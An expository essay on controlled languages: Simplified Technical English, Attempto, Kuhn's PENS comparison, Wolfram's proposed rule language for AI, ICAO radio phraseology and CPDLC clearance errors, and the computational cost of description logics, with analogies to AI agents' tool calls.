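The machinery maker Caterpillar tried a similar approach in 1971. Its mechanics spoke more than 50 languages and had over 20,000 publications to consult, so it created a language of 800 to 1,000 words, based on Basic English, that a mechanic could learn in 30 lessons. Each word officially had one meaning, but many of those meanings were so broad that readers had to rely on context. Caterpillar dropped the language in 1982, partly because it couldn't get its writers to follow the guidelines. The replacement, which it began developing in 1991, has about 70,000 terms with narrow meanings, at least 70 times as many as the first language, and software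 that checks each text against the rules. Caterpillar wanted this second language for translation as well as clarity, so the two aren't directly comparable.

### One approved meaning per word

The aerospace industry introduced Simplified Technical English in 1986, as AECMA Simplified English, to make aircraft maintenance manuals easier to read for people whose first language isn't English. The Simplified Technical English Maintenance Group (STEMG) looks after the standard, now called ASD-STE100. According to STEMG's *About ASD-STE100*, the standard has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words, each with one meaning and one part of speech. The dictionary also lists about 1,200 words that writers should avoid, with suggested alternatives.

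For example, STEMG defines "to fall" as moving down by the force of gravity. A writer can say that a wrench falls into an engine, but has to say that the oil pressure "decreases". A reader who sees "fall" in a manual therefore has only one meaning to consider, instead of the several it has in ordinary English.

Companies may add their own technical nouns and verbs to the 900 words, since no general dictionary could list every part of every aircraft. A manual's clarity therefore also depends on how carefully the company defines its additions.

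A sentence made of approved words can also omit details the reader needs. One of Kuhn's examples, from a warning about fuel tanks, is "the local regulations can make other safety precautions necessary." The technician still has to find out which regulations apply at that airport and what they require.

### How the dictionary changes

Someone has to set the meanings in a controlled dictionary and revise them when they stop working. In *Lexical Management in a Controlled Dictionary* (July 2026), Zambrini and Chiarello traced the roughly 700 entries beginning with A, B or C through 13 editions published between 1986 and 2025. Both belong to the group that maintains the dictionary and had access to its meeting records. They found that 65–75% of the entries never changed substantially. The editors refined the definitions of another 15–25%, and for 5–10% they added or removed the entry or changed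 whether writers could use the word.

"Activate" was on the list of words to avoid for 39 years, with "start" and "operate" among the suggested replacements. In 2025 the editors approved it with a narrow definition. They removed "compound" from the general dictionary in 2017 and reclassified it as a technical noun for a material. Most of the entries added to the dictionary have been words to avoid, so the approved vocabulary has stayed about the same size.

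The definition of "apply" has drifted. The word was approved from the start, with a general meaning that overlapped with several other verbs, but by Issue 7, in 2017, the editors had restricted it to concrete actions on physical components. The narrower definition helps anyone writing a new page, but manuals are not rewritten all at once. Wang and Friginal dated the contents of one airliner's maintenance manual, last revised in June 2024, and found that about 30% came from before 2015 and 36% from 2020 or later. A technician trained on the 2025 dictionary may therefore read "apply" in its narrow sense on a 2012 page that uses the wider one. Reading a newer page with the older sense in mind is less likely to matter, because the new meaning falls within the old one.

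These changes are slow and documented. Zambrini reports in *ASD-STE100 Issue 9* that Issue 9 took three years. By contrast, a supplier may change what a software tool does without notifying its users.

### Experiments with maintenance instructions

Boeing began issuing its manuals in Simplified English in 1990, which gave researchers two versions of the same procedures to compare. *Issues in Conducting Empirical Evaluations of Controlled Languages* (Holmback, Shubert and Spyridakis, 1996) describes an experiment with 130 engineering students. Each student read one version of one of two procedures and answered 20 two-part questions about its content and where that content appeared. With the more complicated procedure, students who read Simplified English understood significantly more and were better at locating information. Simplified English made no significant difference with the easier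 procedure. It didn't save time on either procedure, but the students hadn't been asked to work quickly.

Non-native speakers appeared to gain most, but the groups were too unequal in size to test that. The researchers report which differences were statistically significant but not how large they were, so it is hard to say how many mistakes the language would prevent. They also wrote the questions to target passages where the two versions differed, which was a sensible way to detect an effect but probably exaggerates the benefit for a whole manual. The older manuals were not necessarily well written, so a skilled writer without a restricted dictionary might have achieved the same improvement.

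Chervak, Drury and Ouellette tested 175 working aircraft technicians with 16 job cards in *Simplified English for aircraft workcards* (1996). Comprehension again improved significantly, mainly on the difficult cards and among non-native speakers, of whom there were very few.

The other evidence is weaker. Jahchan and colleagues, two of whom worked for Airbus, reviewed five experiments from the 1990s, including these two. The other three found no significant overall advantage, and readers did not work significantly faster in any of the five. Two of those three, Eckert's and Stewart's, tested only non-native speakers, whom the language is supposed to help most. Eckert's study had 148 participants, all Mexican technician students, so its result is hard to attribute to a tiny sample.

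Most of these experiments tested understanding on paper, but for *Effects of job instruction on maintenance task performance* (2002), Chervak and Drury had people carry out an easy and a difficult task on a small engine. Participants made fewer errors with Simplified English than with the original instructions, but more with a hybrid version. The effect of the language did not depend on the participants' experience or the difficulty of the task. The hybrid may have failed because readers of mixed text can't tell whether a word has its approved meaning or an ordinary one. If so, restricting only part of a document may be worse than leaving it unrestricted.

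Translation is a simpler way to help people who don't read English well. Drury and Ma (2005), in *Language error in aviation maintenance*, tested several aids with 254 maintenance staff at nine sites in Chinese-speaking countries. Only a Chinese translation had a significant effect, making readers about 10% faster. In wider research with 941 participants in Asia, Latin America, Europe and the United States, only translation and language training helped. Simplified English was among the measures that didn't.

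Simplified English might at least make translation easier. Holmback and colleagues had 38 people translate the Boeing procedures into Spanish, Chinese or Japanese. The Spanish translations were significantly more accurate when the source was in Simplified English. The Chinese translations showed no significant difference, and too few people translated into Japanese to test for one.

Together, the experiments reasonably support using Simplified English in difficult procedures but give little reason to expect a benefit elsewhere. Restricting a word to one official meaning helps only if the reader knows that meaning and the word was what made the sentence hard.

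### When simpler text changes the instruction

Shortening a message can remove the information that made it clear. Jahchan and colleagues describe Carol Simpson's 1976 NASA study of spoken cockpit warnings. Pilots responded about a second sooner to full sentences such as "The fuel pressure is low" than to pairs of keywords such as "fuel low", even counting the extra time the sentences took to play. In this example, part of the reason may be that "fuel low" sounds like a warning about fuel quantity.

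Splitting a sentence can do more damage. A recent manual tells technicians to carry out the next step if they expect a hard freeze and expect the tires to stick to the frozen ground. Wang and Friginal wrote a simplified version with two sentences, one telling technicians to do the step if there will be a hard freeze and the other telling them to do it if the tires will freeze to the ground. Either condition alone is now enough, yet their software rated the simplified version 68 percentile points higher for simplicity of syntax.

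But the original instruction applies when both conditions are true, while the simplified one applies when either is. On a freezing night when the tires are unlikely to stick, a technician following the simplified version would do a step that the original doesn't call for. Wang and Friginal were studying readability scores and don't discuss this. Both versions use easy words in their ordinary senses, so checking the words against a dictionary wouldn't reveal the change. Somebody has to work out the logic of the sentence.

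### Attempto: one reading for the machine

Researchers at the University of Zurich have been developing Attempto Controlled English since 1995. A program translates each Attempto sentence into a form of first-order logic, a formal language for statements about individual things and how they relate. The sentences look like ordinary English, but fixed rules determine which reading applies when ordinary English would allow several.

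"A customer inserts a card with a code" is ambiguous in ordinary English, because the code could belong to the card or be something the customer uses to insert it. Attempto's software interprets the sentence in these steps:

1. Every noun must have a determiner, such as "a" or "every". Here "a" states that at least one such thing exists, so the program records a customer, a card and a code.
2. The verb describes an event in which the customer inserts the card.
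3. The phrase "with a code" could describe the card or the inserting. A fixed rule attaches it to the verb, so the program links the code to the event.

In a slightly simplified form, the result is:

```
There are x, y, z and e such that:
  x is a customer, y is a card, z is a code,
  e is an event in which x inserts y,
  e happens with z.
```

The program gives the sentence exactly one reading, but probably not the one the writer intended. Most people would assume that the code is on the card. To say that, the writer must write "A customer inserts a card that carries a code", because another rule attaches a clause beginning with "that" to the noun just before it. The software can show the writer a paraphrase of its interpretation, which gives them a chance to notice the problem, but a colleague who later reads only the original sentence won't see the paraphrase.

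The same thing can happen with a single short word. If the manager of the online shop wrote "A refund needs a receipt", staff would take it as a rule about all refunds. Attempto would record only that at least one refund needs a receipt, so the others could be made without one. The manager should have written "Every refund needs a receipt". Even "Refunds need receipts" would be safer, because Attempto would reject it for lacking determiners and the manager would have to rewrite it.

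Attempto also uses fixed rules to decide what a phrase refers to. After "A customer enters a red card and a blue card", it takes "the card" to mean the blue one, because that was mentioned last. If somebody described Mrs Hale's purchases in order and then wrote "The lamp is broken", the same rule would select the September lamp. A person who noticed the ambiguity would ask her which lamp she meant. Attempto's rule gives the computer a single reading, but that reading may be wrong if the writer didn't specify the lamp.

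Attempto's rules define how words combine but leave the meaning of most nouns, verbs and adjectives to its users. "Every valid card opens an account" has a definite logical structure whether "valid" means unexpired or paid for. Kuhn adds that some conclusions, such as those involving plurals or words like "can" and "must", depend on assumptions that the language doesn't fix. Two programs can therefore translate a text identically and still draw different conclusions from it.

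Kuhn also tested Attempto on readers and reports that they understood it more easily and quickly than a common notation for ontologies, which are formal, machine-readable definitions of the things in a domain and how they relate. This is useful evidence for people who would otherwise have to read that notation. But being easier to understand than a formal notation is a fairly weak test, and the result doesn't establish that an untrained reader will interpret "a" or "with" as the parser does. Similar experiments by other researchers on the Rabbit language had mixed results.

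### What precision costs

Kuhn compares controlled languages on four scales from 1 to 5, which he calls PENS. Precision is how far the text alone determines its meaning. Expressiveness is the range of statements a language allows, judged mainly by logical features such as "every", "not" and "if". Naturalness is how easily speakers of ordinary English can read the language. Simplicity depends on how many pages it takes to describe the language exactly and completely, excluding the word list.

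| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Basic English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Simplified Technical English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Ford's Standard Language | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Attempto | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Formalized-English | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Basic English gets the lowest score for simplicity, the same as ordinary English. Its word list fits on one page, but nobody could write down exact rules for everything those words mean in combination. Simplified Technical English gets the same four scores as Basic English, but the scale is coarse, and two languages in the same class can differ considerably.

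Across the 100 languages, more precise ones tend to be less expressive, with a rank correlation of -0.66 (where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Part of this reflects the languages' purposes. The 54 languages meant to represent formal logic average 4.4 for precision and 2.3 for expressiveness, while the 45 meant to help people understand each other average 2.0 and 4.3. Kuhn also assigned some scores by best guess and gave obscure experiments the same weight as languages in daily use. The correlation describes the choices designers have made and doesn't prove that a more precise language has to be less expressive.

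Formalized-English shows that a designer can make a language both precise and very expressive by giving up readability. Its simple statements look natural, but complicated ones are full of brackets, variables and invented keywords. No language in the survey that is as expressive as English scores above 2 for precision.

Ford's Standard Language is the closest of these to an agent's action vocabulary. Ford's engineers have used it since 1990 to write assembly instructions such as "APPLY GREASE TO RUBBER O-RING AND CORE OPENING". Each instruction begins with a main verb followed by a noun phrase, and a parser checks that it follows the rules. Software can then use the instructions to list the parts needed and calculate how long the work should take. The language gets the lowest score for expressiveness, but this matters little because the engineers only need to describe how to build a car.

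### Wolfram's language for AI rules

Stephen Wolfram, creator of the Wolfram Language, a programming language for describing computations and facts about the world, wants something far more general. In *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* (2016), he revived Gottfried Leibniz's aim of turning law into computation, which he argued was likely to be critical to civilisation's dealings with AI. In *A Short Talk on AI Ethics* (2016), he pointed to existing computable contracts for financial derivatives and said a general "symbolic discourse language" was now within sight. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2018), he said both people and machines should be able to understand this language. He wants it to express contracts, human desires and the principles that AI systems should follow, including a constitution for them.

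Such a language would need the highest score for precision, a nearly equal score for expressiveness, and enough naturalness for the public to read it. None of Kuhn's 100 languages has that combination. Formalized-English comes closest, but few voters would want to read a constitution written in it. Wolfram could still succeed in designing a language that meets all three requirements.

Vocabulary is a harder problem than grammar. Wolfram says that even defining what it means to be nice to humans is "really complicated". With a suitable word list, Attempto can translate "Every assistant respects every human" into a single logical formula in which a relation called "respects" holds between every assistant and every human. But the formula does not determine whether an assistant that withholds bad news from a patient respects her.

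Someone would also have to maintain the definitions. Simplified Technical English has a permanent group of editors for about 900 words, many of them for physical actions and objects. Over four decades, a quarter to a third of the entries that Zambrini and Chiarello studied changed. People disagree much more about "harm" and "consent" than about "apply", and each change to the definition of such a disputed word could alter rules that nobody had voted to change.

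Whoever approves a rule has to know how the machine will interpret it. A legislator who wrote "An AI needs a supervisor" in a language with Attempto's rules would have required supervision for at least one AI, not every AI. Machine translation from plain English doesn't avoid this problem, because models often get the meaning wrong, as they did with PDDL, and someone still has to check the result.

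Wolfram's proposal looks much stronger for rules about things that software already records. Derivatives contracts depend on prices and dates, and Ford's instructions depend on parts and tools. The shop could write "Every refund above $100 needs a manager's approval" in a precise language and have a program enforce it. It could also write "Every employee treats every customer fairly" in that language, but the program couldn't enforce the rule without a definition of "fairly".

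## Air traffic control: fixed messages and free text

Air traffic controllers and pilots also use a restricted vocabulary for actions with serious consequences. A clearance is a controller's permission to do one specific thing, such as climb to a higher level or enter a runway. If a pilot misunderstands it, two aircraft can collide. Safety agencies record many of these errors, so there is evidence of how people act on fixed messages as well as how well they understand them on paper. All of this evidence concerns trained human pilots, so applying it to AI agents is an inference.

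### Standard phrases on the radio

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes standard phraseology, which is fixed wording for routine instructions and reports. Its designers chose words that sound distinct even over a bad radio signal, according to *Non-Standard Phraseology*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary. Pilots say "niner" because "nine" can sound like "five", and "affirm" because "affirmative" ends like "negative".

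Small words can also cause trouble, because "climb to five thousand" can sound like "climb two five thousand", which is 20,000 feet higher. British controllers therefore leave out "to" before a flight level, and say "to altitude" or "to height" before an altitude or height.

Pilots and controllers don't always use standard phraseology. *Pilots/Air Traffic Controllers Phraseology Study* (Said, 2011) reports an online survey of 2,070 pilots and 568 controllers for IATA, the airlines' trade association. Of the pilots, 44% said they encountered non-standard phraseology at least once per flight, and another 38% about once in ten flights. Just over half knew of a procedure or common practice that causes misunderstandings.

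These figures depend on what pilots noticed, remembered and chose to report. The respondents were volunteers, who may have had more complaints than most pilots, and they decided for themselves what counted as non-standard. When asked for airports where people ignore the standard, they named Paris Charles de Gaulle most often, but nearly always because local crews and controllers spoke French to each other. The 44% therefore measures how often pilots think something is irregular, not how often anyone misunderstands a clearance. Airlines' records wouldn't give a reliable count either, because 42% of the pilots never report such events to their company and 57% do so only when safety is affected.

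Among the respondents, controllers most often reported problems with the altitude and speed limits on published departure and arrival routes, and 23% of the pilots' comments on local practices mentioned them too. For example, a departure route may require aircraft to stay below 5,000 feet until a certain point, and the controller may then tell a pilot to climb to 10,000. In some countries the new instruction cancels the limit, and in others the limit still applies. The phrase adds an instruction without specifying which earlier ones to delete. Nilsson and Fikes's operators for robot planning had explicit lists of both additions and deletions.

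### Taxi to holding position

A phrase that is clear to those who learned it can still mislead a visitor. Under ICAO's rules, "taxi to holding position" meant stop short of the runway. North American controllers used "taxi into position and hold" to mean go onto the runway and wait there. In a 2005 alert, the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL cited this difference as the most common phraseology problem for crews based outside Europe. SKYbrary's *Runway Incursion, Taxi to Holding Position* (2022) reproduces the alert.

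A European pilot in Chicago who confused the phrases would stop short of the runway and hold up the queue, but an American pilot in Frankfurt might make the more dangerous mistake of taxiing onto the runway in front of a landing aircraft. ICAO changed its wording to "taxi to holding point" to prevent the second mistake.

The United States took longer to adopt ICAO's phraseology. Its accident investigators recommended the change in July 2000, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not replace "position and hold" with ICAO's "line up and wait" until 30 September 2010, according to the FAA's *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet* (2011). Even ICAO's phrase can be confused with other words. SKYbrary mentions a runway incursion that may have been partly due to a message beginning "While we wait", which can sound like "line up and wait".

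An agent connected to tools from two suppliers could have the same problem, even if each supplier defined its primitives exactly. Both might offer a primitive called `hold_order` that means "delay shipping" in one supplier's tools and "reserve the stock" in the other's.

### Messages with numbers and slots

Controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC) replaces speech with text. The controller picks a numbered template and fills in its slots. For instance, UM21 ("uplink message" 21, sent from the ground to an aircraft) is `AT [time] CLIMB TO [level]`. The pilot answers with another fixed message, usually WILCO ("will comply"), UNABLE or STANDBY. On many aircraft the pilot can also press a LOAD prompt, which copies a new route from the message into the flight management system, the computer that holds the aircraft's route.

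This is very close to a tool call, but while software works from the template number and the slots, the pilots read an English sentence on a small screen. They can't confuse "to" with "two" in writing, and they can reread the message. But a controller can't stress an important word, and SKYbrary's *CPDLC General Safety Considerations* adds that crews no longer overhear the instructions given to other aircraft.

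Only 13% of the pilots in Said's survey reported specific problems with CPDLC. They complained most often about free text, which the system allows alongside fixed messages, and about conditional clearances.

### Clearances to climb later

Aircraft burn fuel as they cross an ocean, become lighter and fly more efficiently higher up, so pilots often ask to climb. If another aircraft is in the way, the controller can send a conditional clearance that permits the climb at a later time. Cardosi and Lennertz (2022), in *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation*, describe a crew who had asked for flight level 390 (about 39,000 feet) and received this, slightly shortened:

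```
UM19   MAINTAIN FL380
UM21   AT 0205 CLIMB TO AND MAINTAIN FL390
UM26   CLIMB TO REACH FL390 BY 0210
UM129  REPORT LEVEL FL390
```

The crew had to stay at level 380 until 02:05 and reach 390 by 02:10. They reported level at 390 at 01:45, twenty minutes before they had permission to start climbing.

Lennertz, Cardosi and Yost (2019), in *The Effects of Conditional Clearances on Altitude Deviations*, investigated such errors for the US Department of Transportation. They analysed nearly 4 million CPDLC messages from 2014 to 2017 in the oceanic airspace run from New York, Oakland and Anchorage, along with separate reports of aircraft at the wrong altitude. They attributed 35 altitude deviations in New York's airspace between January 2014 and June 2018 to pilot error, and 23 of those involved a conditional clearance. Fifteen crews climbed early, all after a message with an "AT" time.

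The table combines their message counts and error counts for New York. The first and third totals come from subtracting the combined messages. The error counts cover six more months than the message counts.

| Clearance | Messages sent, 2014–2017 | Reported errors, January 2014 to June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| "BY" time only | about 172,000 | 4 late climbs |
| "AT" and "BY" times together | 6,289 | 12 early climbs |
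| "AT" time only | about 650 | 3 early climbs |

By these counts, a combined message was about 80 times as likely to lead to a reported error as a "BY" message alone. Errors with combined messages were still rare. Lennertz and colleagues' own estimate, from 2017 data, is one error per 600 combined messages.

The proposed explanation is that pilots see what they expect to see. Across the three centres in 2017, controllers sent the "BY" message 43 times as often as the "AT" message. Pilots are allowed to act on a "BY" message as soon as they receive it, and they get so used to doing this that they overlook an "AT" line when it comes first. In the 1990s, a crew who climbed early reported that both pilots had read the message but the time "did not register in our brains". In another case, a radio operator relaying a two-part clearance by voice passed on only the familiar second part.

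The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few such accounts and on the frequencies, and nobody tested it by varying how often pilots saw each message. Lennertz and colleagues, following an earlier FAA study, single out the combination as especially dangerous. But their New York counts don't show that it is worse than an "AT" message alone, which led to three errors in about 650 messages. Three errors are too few to establish a rate, though they suggest the delayed start may be the main problem. Many of these crews had asked to climb and expected permission regardless of what the second line said.

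One of the pilots who climbed too soon in the 1990s suggested beginning the message by telling the crew to maintain their present level. Portugal made a similar proposal to ICAO's North Atlantic group in 2010, and in 2014–2017 about 95% of New York's combined messages began that way. The extra line may have prevented some errors, but it appeared in 11 of the 15 messages that crews acted on too soon.

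ICAO has also changed the wording of certain messages. Some crews misread "BY" and started to climb at the time or place by which they should have finished. ICAO (2010) warned that "at" and "by" may have different meanings in a pilot's native language. Newer aircraft systems display "AT TIME" and "BEFORE TIME" instead. Each numbered message keeps its meaning when its wording changes, which is the reverse of what happened to "apply" in Simplified Technical English.

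Software on the ground could hold the clearance until 02:05 and then send a plain instruction to climb, so pilots would not need to notice the time. Lennertz and colleagues report that no one had explored this because of its expected cost and complexity. It would be much easier for an agent's harness, which can queue a tool call until its start time.

### A question taken as permission

The errors were more varied in the wider North Atlantic. In 2017, pilots there caused 46 large height deviations. Nine involved a conditional clearance, and only one involved the combined message. In 20 cases the crew climbed without a clearance, and two of those crews had just received a question.

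The question was `WHEN CAN YOU ACCEPT [level]`, which a controller sends to find out when an aircraft will be light enough to fly at a higher level. The matching reply is `WE CAN ACCEPT [level] AT [time]`, and the controller then decides whether to send a clearance. One of the two crews answered by radio that they could accept level 380 at any time, and climbed. The other answered "now" and also climbed.

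Lennertz and colleagues think both errors would have been unlikely if the crew had used the standard reply. Cardosi and Lennertz later found several similar cases in a review of more than 4,000 incident reports. Most of the crews had replied by voice or in free text, but the standard reply did not always prevent the error. One crew at level 340 replied correctly that they could accept level 360 at 20:04. The controller then cleared them to 350, but they flew to 360.

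Pilots may assume that a controller wouldn't ask about a level unless it was available. That is a sensible guess in ordinary conversation, and fixing the wording of the question doesn't prevent it. The controller's reply can also mislead. ICAO's *Oceanic Errors Safety Bulletin* (2017) warns that STANDBY may appear on the same screen as the pilot's original request, and a hurried reader can mistake that request for a clearance.

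The reply's definition is also ambiguous. "We can accept level 380 at 14:00" could mean that the aircraft can start climbing at 14:00 or that it can be at 380 by then. In one case Lennertz and colleagues describe, the pilot apparently meant the start of the climb, but the controller sent a clearance to reach the level by that time. A type check can ensure that the slot contains a valid time, but it can't establish which event the time refers to.

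SKYbrary suggests that controllers send the question only when the aircraft could safely climb. A pilot who mistakes it for a clearance to climb would then do no harm, though the message itself is no clearer.

### Cleared to a point, via a route

UM79, `CLEARED TO [position] VIA [route clearance]`, gives an aircraft a new route as far as a named point, where the aircraft usually rejoins its old route. IATA's *Gander CPDLC Route Clearance Uplinks* (2026) includes an example for a flight across the Atlantic. In it, codes such as 47N050W are latitudes and longitudes, and the names are fixed points on the map.

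```
Filed route:  PORTI 47N050W 49N040W 51N030W 52N020W LIMRI XETBO EVRIN
New message:  CLEARED TO EVRIN VIA SUPRY 46N050W 48N040W 50N030W 51N020W DINIM ELSOX EVRIN
```

The new route crosses the ocean one degree further south and rejoins the filed route at EVRIN. Some pilots have read such messages as permission to fly straight to the named point and skip everything in between. That permission has its own template, UM74, as AIN's *Pilot Errors Prompt FAA Alert on CPDLC Procedures* (2023) notes. The software therefore treats a reroute and a direct clearance as separate messages.

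The display helps to explain the confusion. On some aircraft the new route doesn't appear until the pilot selects LOAD, so the crew first sees a message like "CLEARED TO EVRIN VIA ROUTE CLEARANCE", which names a destination but doesn't show the new route. Cardosi and Lennertz quote a pilot who turned directly towards the named point and said he had assumed "route clearance" meant his original one.

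Loading the message can also leave out part of the clearance. Twenty aircraft that left Teterboro Airport in New Jersey in 2022 flew into the path of arrivals at Newark. According to the FAA's *Recommended Procedures for Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, this probably happened because the crews didn't re-enter their departure procedure by hand after receiving a UM79. They could have made this mistake even if they fully understood the new route.

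Agencies have tried several fixes. US ground systems append the complete route to UM79 as free text, although Cardosi and Lennertz found no data on how well this works. Another fix was to add the phrase "load new route" to alert crews that their route had changed. One pilot, who was used to seeing "revised clearance", thought nothing had changed because the word "revised" was missing. ICAO has since moved the destination to the end of the sentence, so newer displays read `CLEARED [route] TO [position]`. But older aircraft may never receive the update, according to an extract from ICAO's manual circulated by NAV CANADA (2026), which runs Canada's air traffic services. Pilots will see both wordings for years.

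The problem became serious in December 2024, when the control centre at Gander, in Newfoundland, began sending reroutes by CPDLC to flights about to cross the Atlantic. So many confused crews called on the radio that Gander went back to giving these reroutes by voice in May 2025. UM79 and UM80, which reads "CLEARED ROUTE CLEARANCE", both contain a new route. On 27 January 2026 the FAA issued a notice, *Failure to Promptly/Correctly Load Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) Route Uplinks*, to remind pilots that UM79 is not a clearance to fly direct and that UM80 does not mean "cleared as filed".

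The notice also describes a failure in the check that Gander uses. About five minutes after a crew replies WILCO, the controller sends `CONFIRM ASSIGNED ROUTE`, and the flight management system fills in the reply with the route it currently holds. This is a good test of compliance because it relies on the route in the aircraft's computer instead of the pilot's word. However, many crews had replied WILCO and answered the query before loading the new route, so they sent back the old one and set off an alert at Gander.

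NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, reports that Gander recorded 475 lateral errors in 2025, 71% more than the year before. UM79 should not be blamed for the whole increase, because the figure covers every kind of lateral error and Gander gave its pre-ocean reroutes by voice for about two thirds of the year.

Gander returned to CPDLC for these reroutes on 3 July 2026, as NAV CANADA's *AIP Canada Supplement 065/2026* (2026) announced. The template is the same, but the point after "CLEARED TO" is now always on the flight's filed route. Earlier messages could end at a point that wasn't on the filed route, such as ELSOX, which left the aircraft's computer with a gap in the route. Gander fixed this problem by restricting which values may go in the slot, but aircraft with the older display still show the words that pilots misread as "direct".

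### The free-text field

CPDLC also lets controllers and pilots type free text. Designers kept this option because no list of templates covers everything that happens in the air. For example, a pilot using the common message set can ask to go left of a storm or to go right of it, but has no template for asking to be cleared for both sides. Controllers also use free text to explain a template that people misread, as with UM79.

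Free text brings back the ambiguity that the templates removed. One crew avoiding bad weather wrote that they were "deviating left right now", which, according to the incident report, could mean left and right, or left immediately. In a 2001 survey of 318 Boeing 747 pilots, summarised by Cardosi and Lennertz, one pilot had asked to deviate 10 miles to the left and received "CLEAR R10NM". In the same survey, 62% of pilots had switched to voice to resolve a question about a clearance. Voice also lets pilots and controllers go outside the fixed vocabulary. The FAA's *Data Link Communications* requires oceanic controllers to have voice available as a backup and tells them to prefer templates to free text wherever possible.

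As a third option, captains can leave their cleared route on their own authority to avoid danger, though rules still apply. Over the North Atlantic, a pilot who goes five nautical miles or more off track without a clearance should also climb or descend 300 feet, which keeps the aircraft away from the levels that others normally use.

The damage that free text does to automation is harder to see. Boeing's working paper *Inappropriate use of free text* (2015) gives the example of a controller who wanted a crew to change radio frequency on reaching a certain point. The controller typed "AT" and the name of the point as free text, then added the ordinary template for changing frequency. On the screen this looked almost exactly like the standard conditional message, but the aircraft's software had received an unconditional instruction with a comment above it.

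Some aircraft warn the crew if they act on a conditional clearance too early, but only if the controller used the proper template. Some would also load the new setting as soon as the pilot accepted the message. This hardly matters for a radio frequency, but if a controller wrote a climb clearance the same way, the automatically loaded setting would encourage the crew to climb too early.

An AI agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the online shop's `refund` primitive had an optional comment field, and the agent called `refund("1042", 40.00)` with the comment "once the manager approves". Anyone reading the log would see a conditional refund, but the harness would pay Mrs Hale immediately. A free-text field is safe for notes that don't affect the action, but anything that limits the action needs a typed argument.

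Free text can also defeat a check. Boeing found crews answering `CONFIRM ASSIGNED ROUTE` by typing replies such as "ROUTE IS CORRECT". The query was meant to obtain the route in the computer, but these replies gave the controller only the pilot's opinion.

The lasting remedy is to add templates for messages people keep having to type. ICAO's newer message set lets pilots request a deviation to either side of their route. L3Harris (2026), which publishes pilot guidance for the US domestic system, announced new templates for that system in June, covering routes, holding and weather, along with free-text advisories. In the same newsletter, L3Harris reminds pilots that an instruction to hold at a point is not a clearance to fly direct to it.

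## Description logics and OWL: what precise definitions cost

A data link template fixes the wording of a clearance, but pilots still have to learn what the words mean. An ontology states the meanings in a form that software can reason with. People often write ontologies in description logics, a family of languages that define classes of things by logical conditions. These definitions are far more precise than the entries in a controlled dictionary. But with some useful kinds of condition, computers are very slow to work out what a definition implies, so the designers of these languages have to choose what to leave out.

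### Defining a disease

A simple definition of viral pneumonia looks like this:

```
ViralPneumonia ≡ Pneumonia ⊓ ∃causativeAgent.Virus
```

The symbol ≡ means "is exactly", ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "has at least one". In words, viral pneumonia is exactly pneumonia that has at least one virus as a cause. Because the definition works in both directions, software can infer a viral cause when a doctor records viral pneumonia, and can infer viral pneumonia when she records pneumonia caused by a virus.

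Suppose the ontology also contains these two lines, the second of which means that every influenza virus is a virus:

```
InfluenzaPneumonia ≡ Pneumonia ⊓ ∃causativeAgent.InfluenzaVirus
InfluenzaVirus ⊑ Virus
```

Any case of influenza pneumonia is pneumonia with an influenza virus as a cause. An influenza virus is a virus, so the case meets both conditions for viral pneumonia. Influenza pneumonia is therefore a kind of viral pneumonia, even though nobody explicitly classified it that way, and a hospital searching its records for viral pneumonia will also find the influenza cases. This relation is called subsumption. One class subsumes another if the definitions guarantee that every member of the second belongs to the first. A program that works out such relations is called a reasoner.

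Description logics removed an ambiguity in frames, the lists of attributes in which earlier AI programs often stored knowledge. A frame entry such as `child: doctor` could mean that all of a person's children are doctors, that at least one is, or both, and some systems never specified which. *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984) used separate operators for "all" and "some", so the writer has to state which is meant.

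### Two languages that differ by one construct

Brachman and Levesque wanted to know how much a language's expressiveness affects the time needed to determine subsumption. They defined a small language, FL, with four constructs:

```
(AND c1 c2 ...)   things that are c1 and c2 and so on
(ALL r c)         things whose r's are all c's
(SOME r)          things that have at least one r
(RESTR r c)       the relation r, limited to c's
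```

`(RESTR child male)` means "son". A person who has at least one child and whose sons are all lawyers is written `(AND person (SOME child) (ALL (RESTR child male) lawyer))`.

Their second language, FL⁻, is the same except that it has no `RESTR`. To find out whether description A subsumes description B in FL⁻, a program can follow three steps:

1. Remove nested `AND`s, so that each description is a flat list of parts.
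2. Merge all the `ALL` parts about the same relation into one.
3. Look in B for a match for each part of A. A plain class or a `SOME` must appear in B exactly as it is. An `ALL` must match an `ALL` on the same relation, and the descriptions inside the two must pass this same test.

If every part of A has a match, A subsumes B. Brachman and Levesque proved that this method always gives the right answer and that its running time grows at most with the square of the length of the descriptions. It is fast because, after the merging, the program can check each part of A against a single part of B.

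With `RESTR`, parts of B can combine to imply something that none of them implies alone. Take this description of a person:

```
(AND (ALL (RESTR friend (SOME child)) rich)
     (ALL (RESTR friend (ALL child doctor)) rich))
```

The first line means that every friend who has a child is rich, and the second that every friend whose children are all doctors is rich. It follows that all of this person's friends are rich. The first line covers friends with children, and the second covers friends without, because "all her children are doctors" is true of someone who has none. A reasoner has to consider both cases to reach this conclusion, even though FL has no word for "or" or "not". Thirty independent choices like this one could produce about a billion combinations.

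A cleverer method might avoid checking all the combinations in some cases, but probably not in all. Brachman and Levesque showed how to translate sentences of propositional logic into FL descriptions so that one sentence implies another exactly when the second description subsumes the first. A fast method for subsumption in FL would therefore also decide implication in propositional logic quickly. That problem is co-NP-complete, and computer scientists strongly believe that no method can solve every instance of such a problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length).

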